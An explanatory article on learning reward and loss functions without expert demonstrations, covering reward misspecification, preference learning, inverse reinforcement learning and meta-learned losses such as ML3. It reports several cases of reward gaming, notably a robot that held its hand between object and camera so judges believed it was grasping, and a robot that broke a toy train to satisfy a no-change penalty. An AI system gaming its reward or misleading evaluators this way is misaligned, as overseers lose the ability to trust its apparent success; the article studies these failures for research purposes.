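# Learning reward and loss functions without expert demonstrations, and checking them against the intended task

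## What has to be settled before an objective is learned

A machine-learning system improves by changing itself to raise a number, usually called a reward, or to lower one, usually called a loss. Whoever chooses the formula for that number decides what the system will learn to do. In chess the formula is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 for everything else. For much of what people want from a robot or a chatbot, nobody knows how to write the formula, so researchers fit it to data, classically recordings of an expert doing the task well. Often there is no expert to record, so the formula has to come from other evidence, and somebody has to check that it matches what people wanted.

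Take a robot arm that must put a cup on a shelf without breaking a vase that stands in the way.

### States, actions, rewards and losses

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, divides this scene into an agent and an environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so even the arm's own motors belong to it. At each time step the agent receives the *state*, here the joint angles and the positions of the cup and vase, and chooses an *action*, such as a voltage for each motor. It then receives a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, uses "state" only for a complete description of the world and calls a partial view an *observation*, so a vase behind the camera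 is part of the state but missing from the observation.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The *return* adds up the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over randomness in the environment and any randomness in the policy.

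A *loss* measures how far what a model does is from what it should do, and training reduces it. Systems often have both a reward and a loss, because a reward function can itself be trained. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor train one in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). In their worked example, a person has rated three attempts 1, 2 and 0, with 2 the best, while the current reward function ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, and the loss is their mean, two thirds. Training adjusts the reward function to bring its ranking closer to the person's.

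### What "cup on shelf" leaves out

The obvious reward for the arm is 1 when the cup reaches the shelf and 0 at every other step. Suppose the arm can finish at step 50 by sweeping through the vase, or at step 60 by going round it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first route has a return of 0.61 and the second 0.55, so training favours breaking the vase. Without discounting, both routes have a return of 1, so the reward doesn't favour either.

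In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and "will probably knock over the vase" in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract 1 from the reward if the robot breaks it. If the robot's arm would hit the vase at step 30, the destructive route then returns about −0.14, less than the careful route. But the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list and penalise every disruption.

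An agent penalised for any change to its environment will also resist changes that it did not cause. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) put a toy train on a track in a simulated room and penalised the robot for any departure from the room's starting condition. The robot immediately broke the train to stop it from moving.

The textbook's advice is that a reward should convey what people want and leave out how to get it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. The advice is sound for chess, but what people want is harder to separate from how to get it in a kitchen, where people care about a vase in the robot's way even though it affects only the route the robot takes with a cup. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues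 (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to push a package to a target. Under an early version of the reward, it always succeeded, but it leaned its torso on the box instead of pushing with both hands as intended. A vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) compared videos of the robot with the instruction and scored the match at 0.30 out of 1.

Robot benchmarks still mostly record the final outcome, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) measured what this misses by testing three current robot policies in simulated homes with 6 to 15 obstacles in the arm's path. The ordinary success rate depends only on the end state. A stricter rate also counts an attempt as failed if a bystander object shifts by more than a centimetre or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about six degrees), or if the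 robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons. Under the stricter measure, the best policy fell from 0.61 to 0.48, and the others from 0.47 to 0.33 and from 0.40 to 0.28. So between a fifth and a third of the ordinary successes involved contact of this kind, which a reward for success alone would not register. The figures don't prove that such a reward taught the policies to hit things, because they had learned from demonstrations by a planner that avoids collisions.

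Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, wrote separate specifications for success and safety, and found that 6 to 21% of successful runs violated the safety one. Rewarding safety alone doesn't work either, because an arm that never moves perfectly satisfies a reward for keeping a vase intact. Policies without extra training on the benchmark's tasks looked 78 to 83% safe, largely because they often did nothing. Of the runs where they engaged with the task at all, 30 to 54% ended in a violation.

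### What remains without an expert

An expert demonstration is a recording of someone or something performing the task well. Without demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning cannot be used in its usual form, which infers a reward from them. But demonstrations can be impractical. The Stanford CS 224R lecture slides *Learning Rewards* point out that an expert's body may move in ways the robot's cannot, and that for some tasks nobody can provide a demonstration at all.

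Without expert demonstrations, people can still measure how an attempt turned out, compare or rate attempts, collect pictures of success, infer something about what is wanted from the state in which earlier occupants left a room, or ask another model for its judgment. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), used non-experts' choices between pairs of short clips. Someone who cannot steer a robot arm past a vase can still tell in which clip the vase broke.

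The line between learning with and without expert demonstrations is not sharp. The Stanford slides describe a robot that learned from pictures of success, but the pictures were the final frames of 50 demonstrations, so the method still relied on an expert. A photograph of a cup that someone placed by hand would have avoided this. Learning from traces of earlier activity also depends on people having behaved competently, although nobody has to record them. Shah and colleagues argue that if a vase is still whole in a room where people have been walking about, they presumably took care.

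A single comparison between trajectories probably gives less information about the reward than a single demonstration. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that for simple reward functions one comparison halves the set of candidates, while in their example one demonstration leaves fewer, because the demonstrator has in effect chosen among every possible trajectory. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contains a proof that comparisons, taken as a whole, leave less ambiguity than demonstrations do. This is because a comparison can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration only ranks the expert's path above others from the same starting point. Working without an expert therefore mostly means asking more questions.

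Jeon and colleagues also supply a common way to read all these signals. Each is a choice that a person made from some set of options, and the person was roughly rational about it. If option c leads to behaviour with reward r(c), the probability of choosing it is

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. For two clips worth 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 chooses the better clip 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 about 95%. Switching the robot off fits the scheme too, since the person could have let it carry on. So does a hand-written reward: "cup on shelf" is evidence about the intended reward, from a designer who may not have been thinking of vases. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, ratings among them.

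| Signal | What it requires of people | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | A test that scores finished attempts | The score counts everything that matters, and many attempts are affordable |
| Comparisons | Watching two attempts and picking the better | The judge can see what matters and usually picks correctly |
| Ratings | Watching one attempt and grading it | Better attempts get higher grades |
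| Examples of success | Pictures or other records of the finished task, often of failures as well | The end state reveals success, and the route does not matter |
| State of the world | Nothing new, but people must have acted there before | The designer knows how the world changes by itself, and people had occasion to disturb what they care about |
| Corrections and switching off | Someone present to push the arm or press the button | The person would have left a good attempt alone |
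| A model's judgment | A written instruction | The model can detect the failure and applies the standard people would |

According to the Stanford slides, comparisons are easier to give than scores, but Kharyal and colleagues cite a study in which people found rating less taxing than comparing. Comparisons and ratings also carry different information. If the vase breaks in both clips, a comparison can't show that both were bad.

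### Task, signal and learned objective

Engineers tend to use the word "reward" for three separate things. The *intended task* is what people want done, such as putting a cup on a shelf without breaking a vase or doing anything else they would have objected to had they thought of it. The *signal* is the evidence that stands in for the task, such as five hundred choices between pairs of clips. The *learned objective* is a function fitted to the signal, typically a neural network, which can then score any attempt, including kinds no judge has seen. Errors can arise between the task and the signal, and between the signal and the learned objective.

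OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known case in which the signal did not match the task. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the human judges approved. Fitting their choices perfectly would have reproduced the mistake, as would collecting more choices from the same camera angle. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding visual cues to the scene. A signal can also omit the vase. The vase may be outside the frame, or the photograph of success may show only the shelf. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated rooms, the vase stood so far from anyone's usual path that finding it intact was no evidence that anyone had taken care to avoid it, and the robot broke it.

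The learned objective can also be wrong when the signal is right. A reward model, a network trained to give rewards, is a proxy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the comparisons don't fully determine the model's rewards outside the situations they cover. Suppose the judges always preferred the intact vase, and the vase stood on the left in every clip. A network that scores the arm higher for keeping right would agree with all five hundred choices, but its scores would stop matching the judges' preferences if the vase were moved. Training a policy on the network makes such errors more likely to surface, because the search for high scores can lead to states the network never trained on.

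Something close to this happens in practice. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, gave three current robot reward models a video of two hands lifting a lid and setting it down, with an instruction not to hit a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. On a larger set of robot videos, the models ranked pairs of attempts the same way as human evaluators 72 to 77% of the time for picking and placing, but only 52 to 62% for using tools. Guessing would get 50%. Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to the shortage of failed attempts in the training data. The training signal also contributes, because two of the three models learned from labels of progress through a task, and a robot can make steady progress while it knocks things over.

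Validation has to check both how well the learned reward matches the training signal and how well that signal matches the intended task, because a reward model can pass one check and fail the other. The most common test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the better item higher. If a vase breaks where the judges can't see it, a model that copies their judgments exactly still gets 100%. Detecting that error requires evidence from outside the judges' comparisons, such as footage from a second camera or a count of broken vases.

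Lee and colleagues' formal statement of reward design suggests a more direct test, which is to train a policy on the reward and score how well its behaviour matches the instruction. If the score is low, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. A high score is only as trustworthy as the scoring method, which in their experiments was a vision-language model watching videos, itself another proxy for the task.

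## Inverse reinforcement learning and its need for an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. It is the oldest way of learning a reward instead of writing one by hand, and methods that don't need an expert reuse much of its mathematics.

### From controllers to rewards

Engineers who design a controller, such as an autopilot, usually choose a cost and then compute the control law that minimises it. *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) posed the reverse problem of finding all the costs for which a given control law is optimal. Kalman solved it for linear systems whose behaviour does not change over time, with quadratic costs and a single control input. In 1994 Boyd, El Ghaoui, Feron and Balakrishnan treated systems with several inputs in a book on linear matrix inequalities, a type of constraint that computers can solve efficiently.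 An engineer could then search numerically for a cost for which a given controller was optimal, or establish that none existed.

A robot arm next to a vase fits neither treatment, since its movements aren't linear and the cost of breaking the vase isn't quadratic. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, restated the problem for reinforcement learning, which allows any states, actions and rewards. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount two of the reasons. One was to model people and animals, whose rewards are hard to specify. The other was that a reward should carry over to new circumstances better than a policy. If the arm's motors become noisier, its old movements may fail, but a reward for a shelved cup and an intact vase still describes the task, and the arm can train on it again.

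Russell also saw the main difficulty, which is that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward behind it, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

### Why a reward of zero always fits

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Take a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state, and use "action 1" for whatever the expert does in each state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

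(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, one per state. Each row of the table P₁ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to every possible next state after action 1, and Pₐ is the same table for action a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount rate. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + …, which is the return from each state if the expert's policy runs forever. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action follows, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For every current state, the expected return from the next state must therefore be at least as high after action 1 as after action a.

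If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so the condition holds whatever the expert did. It also holds for any constant reward.

For example, suppose an arm with only one state repeatedly chooses between two actions, going round a vase and sweeping through it, and the expert always goes round. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the reward has to depend on the action to distinguish them. The condition then reduces to r(round) ≥ r(through). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 1 and 0.999, or 0 and 0. An arm trained with both rewards at 0 has no incentive to avoid the vase.

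Ng and Russell's remedy, which they call a heuristic, was to pick the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Nothing limits the difference r(round) − r(through), so the method needs a cap on rewards. The version in lecture slides from Brown University (2024) includes this cap and also subtracts a penalty for the total size of the rewards, which favours answers with few non-zero entries. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the widest margin gives 1 for going round and −1 for sweeping through. If the penalty is more than one point per unit of reward, it outweighs the margin and the best answer is again 0 for both. Even when the method works, the −1 comes from the cap, because the expert's choices only show that going round is at least as good as sweeping through.

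### Matching the expert without finding the reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) avoids the ambiguity when the goal is a good policy rather than the true reward. Its example is highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance to other cars, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could write down the right weights for these factors.

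They assumed that the reward is a sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another one, weighted by a vector w. A policy's *feature expectations*, μ, are the discounted sums of each feature along a trajectory, averaged over the policy's trajectories. The policy's expected return is then w·μ. Two policies with the same μ earn the same expected return for every w, so a policy that matches the expert's μ performs as well as the expert even if w is unknown.

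The algorithm starts with a random policy and finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms it by the widest margin. It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the collection, and looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy collected so far. It stops when no weights let the expert outperform them all by more than a chosen tolerance ε. Some random mixture of the policies then has a return within ε of the expert's under the true reward, even if the algorithm never found that reward.

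Abbeel and Ng also derived how many recorded trajectories are enough:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and δ the accepted chance of failure. With ten features, a discount rate of 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 1 on a scale where returns reach at most 10, this comes to about 12,000 trajectories. It is a worst-case bound and a real task may need far fewer, but it gives a sense of how much an expert might have to supply. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the list doesn't include the vase, a policy can match the expert on every listed feature and still break it.

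### Treating demonstrations as evidence

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so there may be no useful reward under which their behaviour is exactly optimal. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. The approach needs a model of how often an expert errs, typically one in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of the best return available after it.

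Suppose that, in ten choices, the demonstrator goes round the vase nine times and sweeps through once. If the rewards for going round and sweeping through are both 0, the two actions are equally likely, and this sequence of choices has a probability of about 0.001. If the rewards are 2.2 and 0, its probability is 0.039, about forty times higher. Someone who thought the two pairs of rewards equally likely beforehand should now favour the second by about 40 to 1, because the all-zero reward predicts the behaviour badly. The distribution still reflects the remaining uncertainty, since rewards of 3.2 and 1 explain the ten choices exactly as well as 2.2 and 0. But calculating such a distribution takes a lot of computation, and the method has worked mainly in small environments.

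Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the probabilities but looked for a single best-fitting reward. Many distributions over trajectories match the expert's feature totals, and some of them favour particular routes for no reason found in the features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the match allows. In an environment without randomness, it gives a trajectory ζ the probability

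P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(R(ζ′)),

where R(ζ) is the trajectory's total reward and the sum runs over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes one about 2.7 times as likely. Jeon and colleagues' formula for human choices has the same shape, with β = 1 and whole trajectories as the options.

The algorithm raises a feature's weight if the feature appears more often in the demonstrations than the model predicts, and lowers it if the feature appears less often. When the demonstrated and predicted frequencies agree, the feature expectations match, as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires. If the demonstrator goes round the vase nine times out of ten, the fitted gap between the two vase rewards is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the demonstrator goes round all ten times, the gap grows without limit, so the algorithm needs some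 way to keep the weights from becoming too large.

Applying the formula to whole trajectories rather than single actions changes the probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential to one action at a time, as in the Bayesian work, splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Under such a model, the route with the highest reward may not be the most likely.

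"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The features included road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement is modest, and the drivers had supplied thousands of trips.

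The sum Z is manageable for a road map and hopeless for a robot arm with seven joints, which can move in endlessly many ways. From 2016, researchers estimated it from the behaviour of a policy that they trained alongside the reward. Finn, Levine and Abbeel did so directly in guided cost learning. In the same year Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for fooling it. GAIL produces a policy, without a reward that anyone can reuse on a new problem. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2017, builds a reusable reward into the discriminator. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, write the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert as

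D = exp(R(s)) / (exp(R(s)) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. The discriminator can improve its guesses only by raising R in states that are typical of the expert and lowering it in states typical of the learner. The learner meanwhile trains on R, which draws it towards the expert's states.

### Where the expert becomes the problem

All of these methods need someone who can already do the task. Arora and Doshi describe one of the field's best-known successes, a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward over 24 features, which was inferred from recordings of an expert pilot. Even where such a pilot exists, the recordings may be expensive or the flying may be poor.

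Even good demonstrations cover only some of the states a robot may encounter, and a reward can fit those states closely while giving no useful guidance elsewhere. Szot and colleagues showed this with a task in which a point had to move across a plane to a goal in the centre. From four demonstrations of five steps each, AIRL learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. When they used this reward to train new policies from starting positions that the demonstrations had not covered, the policies ended at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal. Computing the maximum-entropy solution exactly, without sampling, still gave 0.36.

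Their own method, BC-IRL, reached 0.04. Its inner loop trains a policy on the current reward. Its outer loop compares the policy's actions with the expert's, using the squared difference as a loss. It uses calculus to find how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy, and therefore the loss, then adjusts the reward to reduce the loss. Because the policy explores while it trains, the reward has to guide it from places the expert never visited. The learned reward was a smooth bowl with its best point near the goal.

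The averages for the point are rough, since each comes from three training runs and the standard errors for AIRL and exact maximum entropy, 0.78 and 0.62, are larger than the averages. The main problem with AIRL's overfitted reward was that policies learned slowly from it. With three times as much training, they reached 0.08, because the arms of the X meet at the goal and a policy eventually finds them by chance.

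The difference was clearer on a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm had to reach a target position. Szot and colleagues used 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 20 centimetres wide, then widened the cube and trained new policies on the learned rewards.

| Width of the target region | BC-IRL's reward | AIRL's reward | AIRL's original policy, reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% |
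| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% |

In the middle row, retraining on AIRL's reward succeeded far more often than reusing the policy learned with it, which supports Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies. In the last row, retraining on AIRL's reward no longer had this advantage. Whether a learned reward transfers depends on how it was learned. A test under the original conditions would not have revealed this difference between AIRL and BC-IRL, since AIRL succeeded 96% of the time there and BC-IRL 100%.

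BC-IRL still needs demonstrations because its outer loop measures the distance between a policy's actions and an expert's. But the loop evaluates a reward by the behaviour of a policy trained on it, and Szot and colleagues point out that other objectives could replace the comparison with an expert.

### Demonstrators who never get it right

Two papers from May 2026 learn from behaviour without assuming that it is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators. Ordinary methods handle such demonstrators poorly because fitting a reward by maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their habitual mistakes.

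Kim and colleagues assign each demonstrator a number ε, an upper limit on how far that person's average reward falls short of the best possible. They keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

In the vase example, the two rewards can be scaled to be non-negative and sum to 1, as Kim and colleagues do. Suppose a demonstrator goes round the vase eight times out of ten, with a limit of 0.1 on the average reward lost to errors. If going round is better, the two errors in ten lose an average of 0.2 times the gap between the rewards, so the gap can be at most 0.5. If sweeping through is better, the other eight choices are the errors, and the gap can be at most 0.125. The reward for going round can therefore be anywhere between 0.44 and 0.75, so breaking the vase could still be slightly better. Adding a second demonstrator who always goes round, with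 a limit of 0.01, raises the lower end to 0.495.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that remain possible, and that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time in situations no earlier one had shown and has a low enough limit on its mistakes. They also bound the remaining error in two ways. The first bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires that for every seriously wrong reward there is a demonstrator whose mistakes nearly reach its limit under a correct reward and would exceed it under the wrong one. For maximum-entropy and ranking-based estimators, by contrast, they construct cases where a fixed error remains however small the first bound is.

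One test of this used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. It measured how far the truly optimal policy appeared to fall short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, compared with a drop from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy. In another test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was fine-tuned on five demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five, the learned scores favoured the correct answer over one with at most a single error 75% of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get.

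The theorems assume that the declared limits are true. The theorem that doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator also requires some limits to be nearly exact. In practice, nobody may know these limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, but that requires a separate measure of task performance.

The old degeneracy also remains. Requiring the rewards to sum to 1 excludes the all-zero reward, but a reward that is equal for every action still passes every test. It even counts as perfect under the error bounds, because they measure how far the optimal policy falls short, and no policy falls short under a constant reward. To avoid constant rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. This is close to the margin Ng and Russell used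 in 2000.

### Watching someone who is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a single person who improves over time, such as a viewer who samples several film genres before settling on thrillers. An observer sees the person's choices but not the rewards, and tries to infer what the person likes.

How much the observer can infer depends on how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, which theorists call *no regret*. The observer can then identify good actions by assuming that the last action the learner took in a state is the best one there. In a problem with one state, the observer's total shortfall exceeds the learner's by at most 1. But no method can reliably recover the rest of the reward. A learner who always picks the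 same action may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, or may value everything equally, and the observer can never tell which, however long they watch.

The observer can learn more from someone whose mistakes are informative. In the paper's other model, the learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its estimated reward), and the estimates converge on the true rewards. Bad mistakes are then rarer than small ones, so the observer can estimate how much worse each alternative is by counting how often the learner takes each action, taking logarithms and dividing by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of time. A similar result holds for many states, with more weight on the states that the learner visits often.

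The result gives little information about actions the learner rarely takes, because the bound grows as an action becomes rarer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open two conjectures about whether an observer can also predict a fully trained learner's choice probabilities with similarly small error. They also acknowledge that the model represents human limitations poorly, because people in it eventually estimate every reward perfectly.

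The observer must also know β in advance. Going round the vase nine times out of ten implies a reward gap of 2.2 if β is 1, but 1.1 if β is 2. The observer can't tell from behaviour alone which is right, because doubling β and halving the gap leaves every probability unchanged.

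## Learning a loss function from a task loss

BC-IRL uses expert demonstrations only to score the policies trained on its learned rewards. If a test can score those policies instead, the same two loops work without demonstrations. The test's result is a *task loss*, which measures how well a learner performs the task after training on the learned objective.

Bechtle, Molchanov and colleagues put this into practice in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (2021) with a method called ML3, which they first released in 2019. A learner can often train on the task loss directly, but Bechtle and colleagues give two reasons to learn a second loss. The learner may reach a good result in fewer steps, and the learned loss can include information available only during development, such as physical quantities that a simulator exposes and a real robot doesn't.

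### The two update equations

Let θ stand for the learner's parameters and f for its prediction from an input x. The learned loss M is a small neural network with parameters φ, which takes the prediction and the correct answer y and returns a number. In the inner loop, the learner takes one gradient step to reduce that number:

θ′ = θ − α · ∂M/∂θ

Here ∂M/∂θ is the rate at which the learned loss rises as θ rises, and α is the inner step size. The outer loop then computes the task loss L of the updated learner, for example its squared error, and adjusts the learned loss:

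φ′ = φ − η · ∂L/∂φ

The outer step size is η. The formula for L doesn't contain φ, but φ influenced the inner step, which changed the learner's parameters and therefore its predictions. The chain rule multiplies these effects together:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂f · ∂f/∂θ′ · ∂θ′/∂φ, where ∂θ′/∂φ = −α · ∂²M/∂φ∂θ

The second derivative at the end is how much a small change in the learned loss would have changed the gradient the learner followed. Standard software can compute all of this automatically.

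ML3 repeats the cycle many times, repeatedly restarting with a learner that has random parameters. It updates φ after each inner step, which Bechtle and colleagues found worked better than waiting for several steps. Waiting would also require backpropagating through all of those steps. When the outer loop ends, φ stays fixed and new learners train on M alone. In supervised learning they still need correct answers, because y is one of M's inputs.

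### An example with one parameter

Suppose the model is f = θx and the learned loss is φ(y − θx)², where φ is a single number. The task loss is the squared error, (y − θx)². The learner starts at θ = 0 with one example, x = y = 1, and the inner step size is 0.1.

The gradient of the learned loss is −2φ, so one inner step takes θ to 0.2φ and gives a task loss of (1 − 0.2φ)². At φ = 1 this is 0.64. The three factors in the chain rule are −1.6, 1 and 0.2, so the gradient of the task loss with respect to φ is −0.32. Since this gradient is negative, the outer loop raises φ. With an outer step size of 1, φ becomes 1.32, and the next learner that starts from θ = 0 has a task loss of 0.54 after its step. The best value is φ = 5, which takes the learner to the right answer, θ = 1, in one step.

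On a new task with x = y = 2, the correct θ is still 1 and the initial loss is 4. With φ = 5, one step takes θ to 4, and the loss rises to 36. Every further step triples the error. With φ = 1, one step takes θ to 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.16.

The outer loop had learned a step size that suited one task. Only the product of φ and α affects the inner step, so setting φ = 5 has the same effect as multiplying α by five. For any positive φ, the learned loss is lowest at the same θ. Training on both tasks together would give φ ≈ 1.31, which almost solves the second task in one step but leaves a loss of about 0.55 on the first. A neural network can represent much more than a multiplier, but a low task loss after a few steps doesn't show whether it has learned more than that.

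### When the learner is a policy

For a robot arm, the task loss depends on where the arm ends up, so the chain rule must include the physics as well as the policy. ML3 can do this in two ways.

The model-based version trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The policy acts inside this predicted world, and M scores the resulting trajectory τ together with the goal g:

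θ′ = θ − α · ∂M(τ, g)/∂θ

The updated policy then acts in the same physics model and produces a trajectory τ′. Its task loss is L = −E[R(τ′)], the negative of its expected return. The outer gradient passes back through the reward function, the physics model and the policy, so all three must be differentiable. The policy also runs occasionally on the real system to collect data for correcting the model's predictions. After the outer loop finishes, new policies can train on M without the physics model.

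The model-free version has no predicted physics to differentiate. It uses a standard policy-gradient formula as the task loss:

L = −E[R(τ′) · Σ log π′(aₜ|sₜ)]

The sum runs over the steps of the trajectory, and π′ is the updated policy. Reducing L makes the actions in high-return trajectories more likely. L uses only the value of the return, so the return can come from a measurement that can't be differentiated, but each score requires running the policy on the real system. The inputs to M are the sampled states and actions, the policy's probabilities for those actions, and the goal.

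### The ML3 experiments

These early experiments used small tasks and loss networks with two hidden layers of 40 units each.

For regression, Bechtle and colleagues trained a loss on 100 points from a single sine curve and tested it on ten curves with other heights and offsets. For classification, they trained a loss on one task, telling two classes of digits apart, and tested it on four others. In both cases, new learners did better with the learned loss than with the task loss. But the step size was fixed at 0.001 for both losses, and a learned loss can be steeper, which makes each update larger. The comparison therefore can't show whether the learned loss helped because it had a better shape or because it had the effect of a better step size.

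In the model-based experiments, a point moving on a plane and a simulated two-link arm each had to reach a target. The point's training targets were all on the right side of the plane, and its test targets were on the left. Policies approached their targets faster with the learned loss than with the task loss, here the final distance to the target. The loss network also chose the step size in these experiments.

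In the model-free experiments, a robot arm had to reach a target and a four-legged robot had to run to one. Bechtle and colleagues compared the learned loss with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Policies trained on the learned loss needed on average 5 times fewer samples than PPO to reach 80% of task performance. This comparison excludes the samples used in the outer loop to learn the loss, so the method saves samples overall only if people reuse the loss on enough new tasks.

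A learned loss also worked for policies it had not been trained with. Bechtle and colleagues learned a loss using two-layer policies, then used it to train policies of four different depths. Results varied only mildly between depths compared with between tasks.

Another set of experiments gave the outer loop extra information. In one, the model sin(ωx) had to recover the frequency of a sine wave from 1,000 points. Squared error has many local minima in ω, so gradient descent often gets stuck. Bechtle and colleagues replaced the task loss with the squared distance between ω and the true frequency. The resulting learned loss had a single minimum, even though its only inputs were the curve's values and the model's predictions. In another experiment, where an underpowered car must first back away from a hill to climb it, they added intermediate goals to the task loss. Policies trained on the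 resulting loss reached the top after a few updates, while those trained without the extra goals never did. One experiment used expert trajectories as the extra information, but the method doesn't require them.

ML3 did worst in a test without such information. The learner had to predict the motor torques that would produce a desired movement of the two-link arm. When the task loss measured only errors in torque, the learned loss trained a worse predictor than plain squared error did. Bechtle and colleagues concluded that this task loss contained too little information to learn from. When the task loss instead compared the learner's estimate of the arm's inertia with the simulator's true values, the learned loss beat squared error, both on this arm and on a simulated arm with seven joints. Using this task loss requires knowing the true inertia while the loss is being learned.

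### Losses that change during training

ML3 chooses its loss by the result of one training step from random parameters, but a neural network may need a hundred thousand steps. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* that this biases the method towards losses that work well at the start of training and badly at the end. ML3 could take more of these inner steps before judging a loss, but computation grows in proportion to their number, according to Zhang, Li and Giannakis (2025) in *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning*. In one of Raymond and colleagues' image-recognition tests, going from 1 inner step to 20 lowered ML3's error only from 10.2% to 9.7%.

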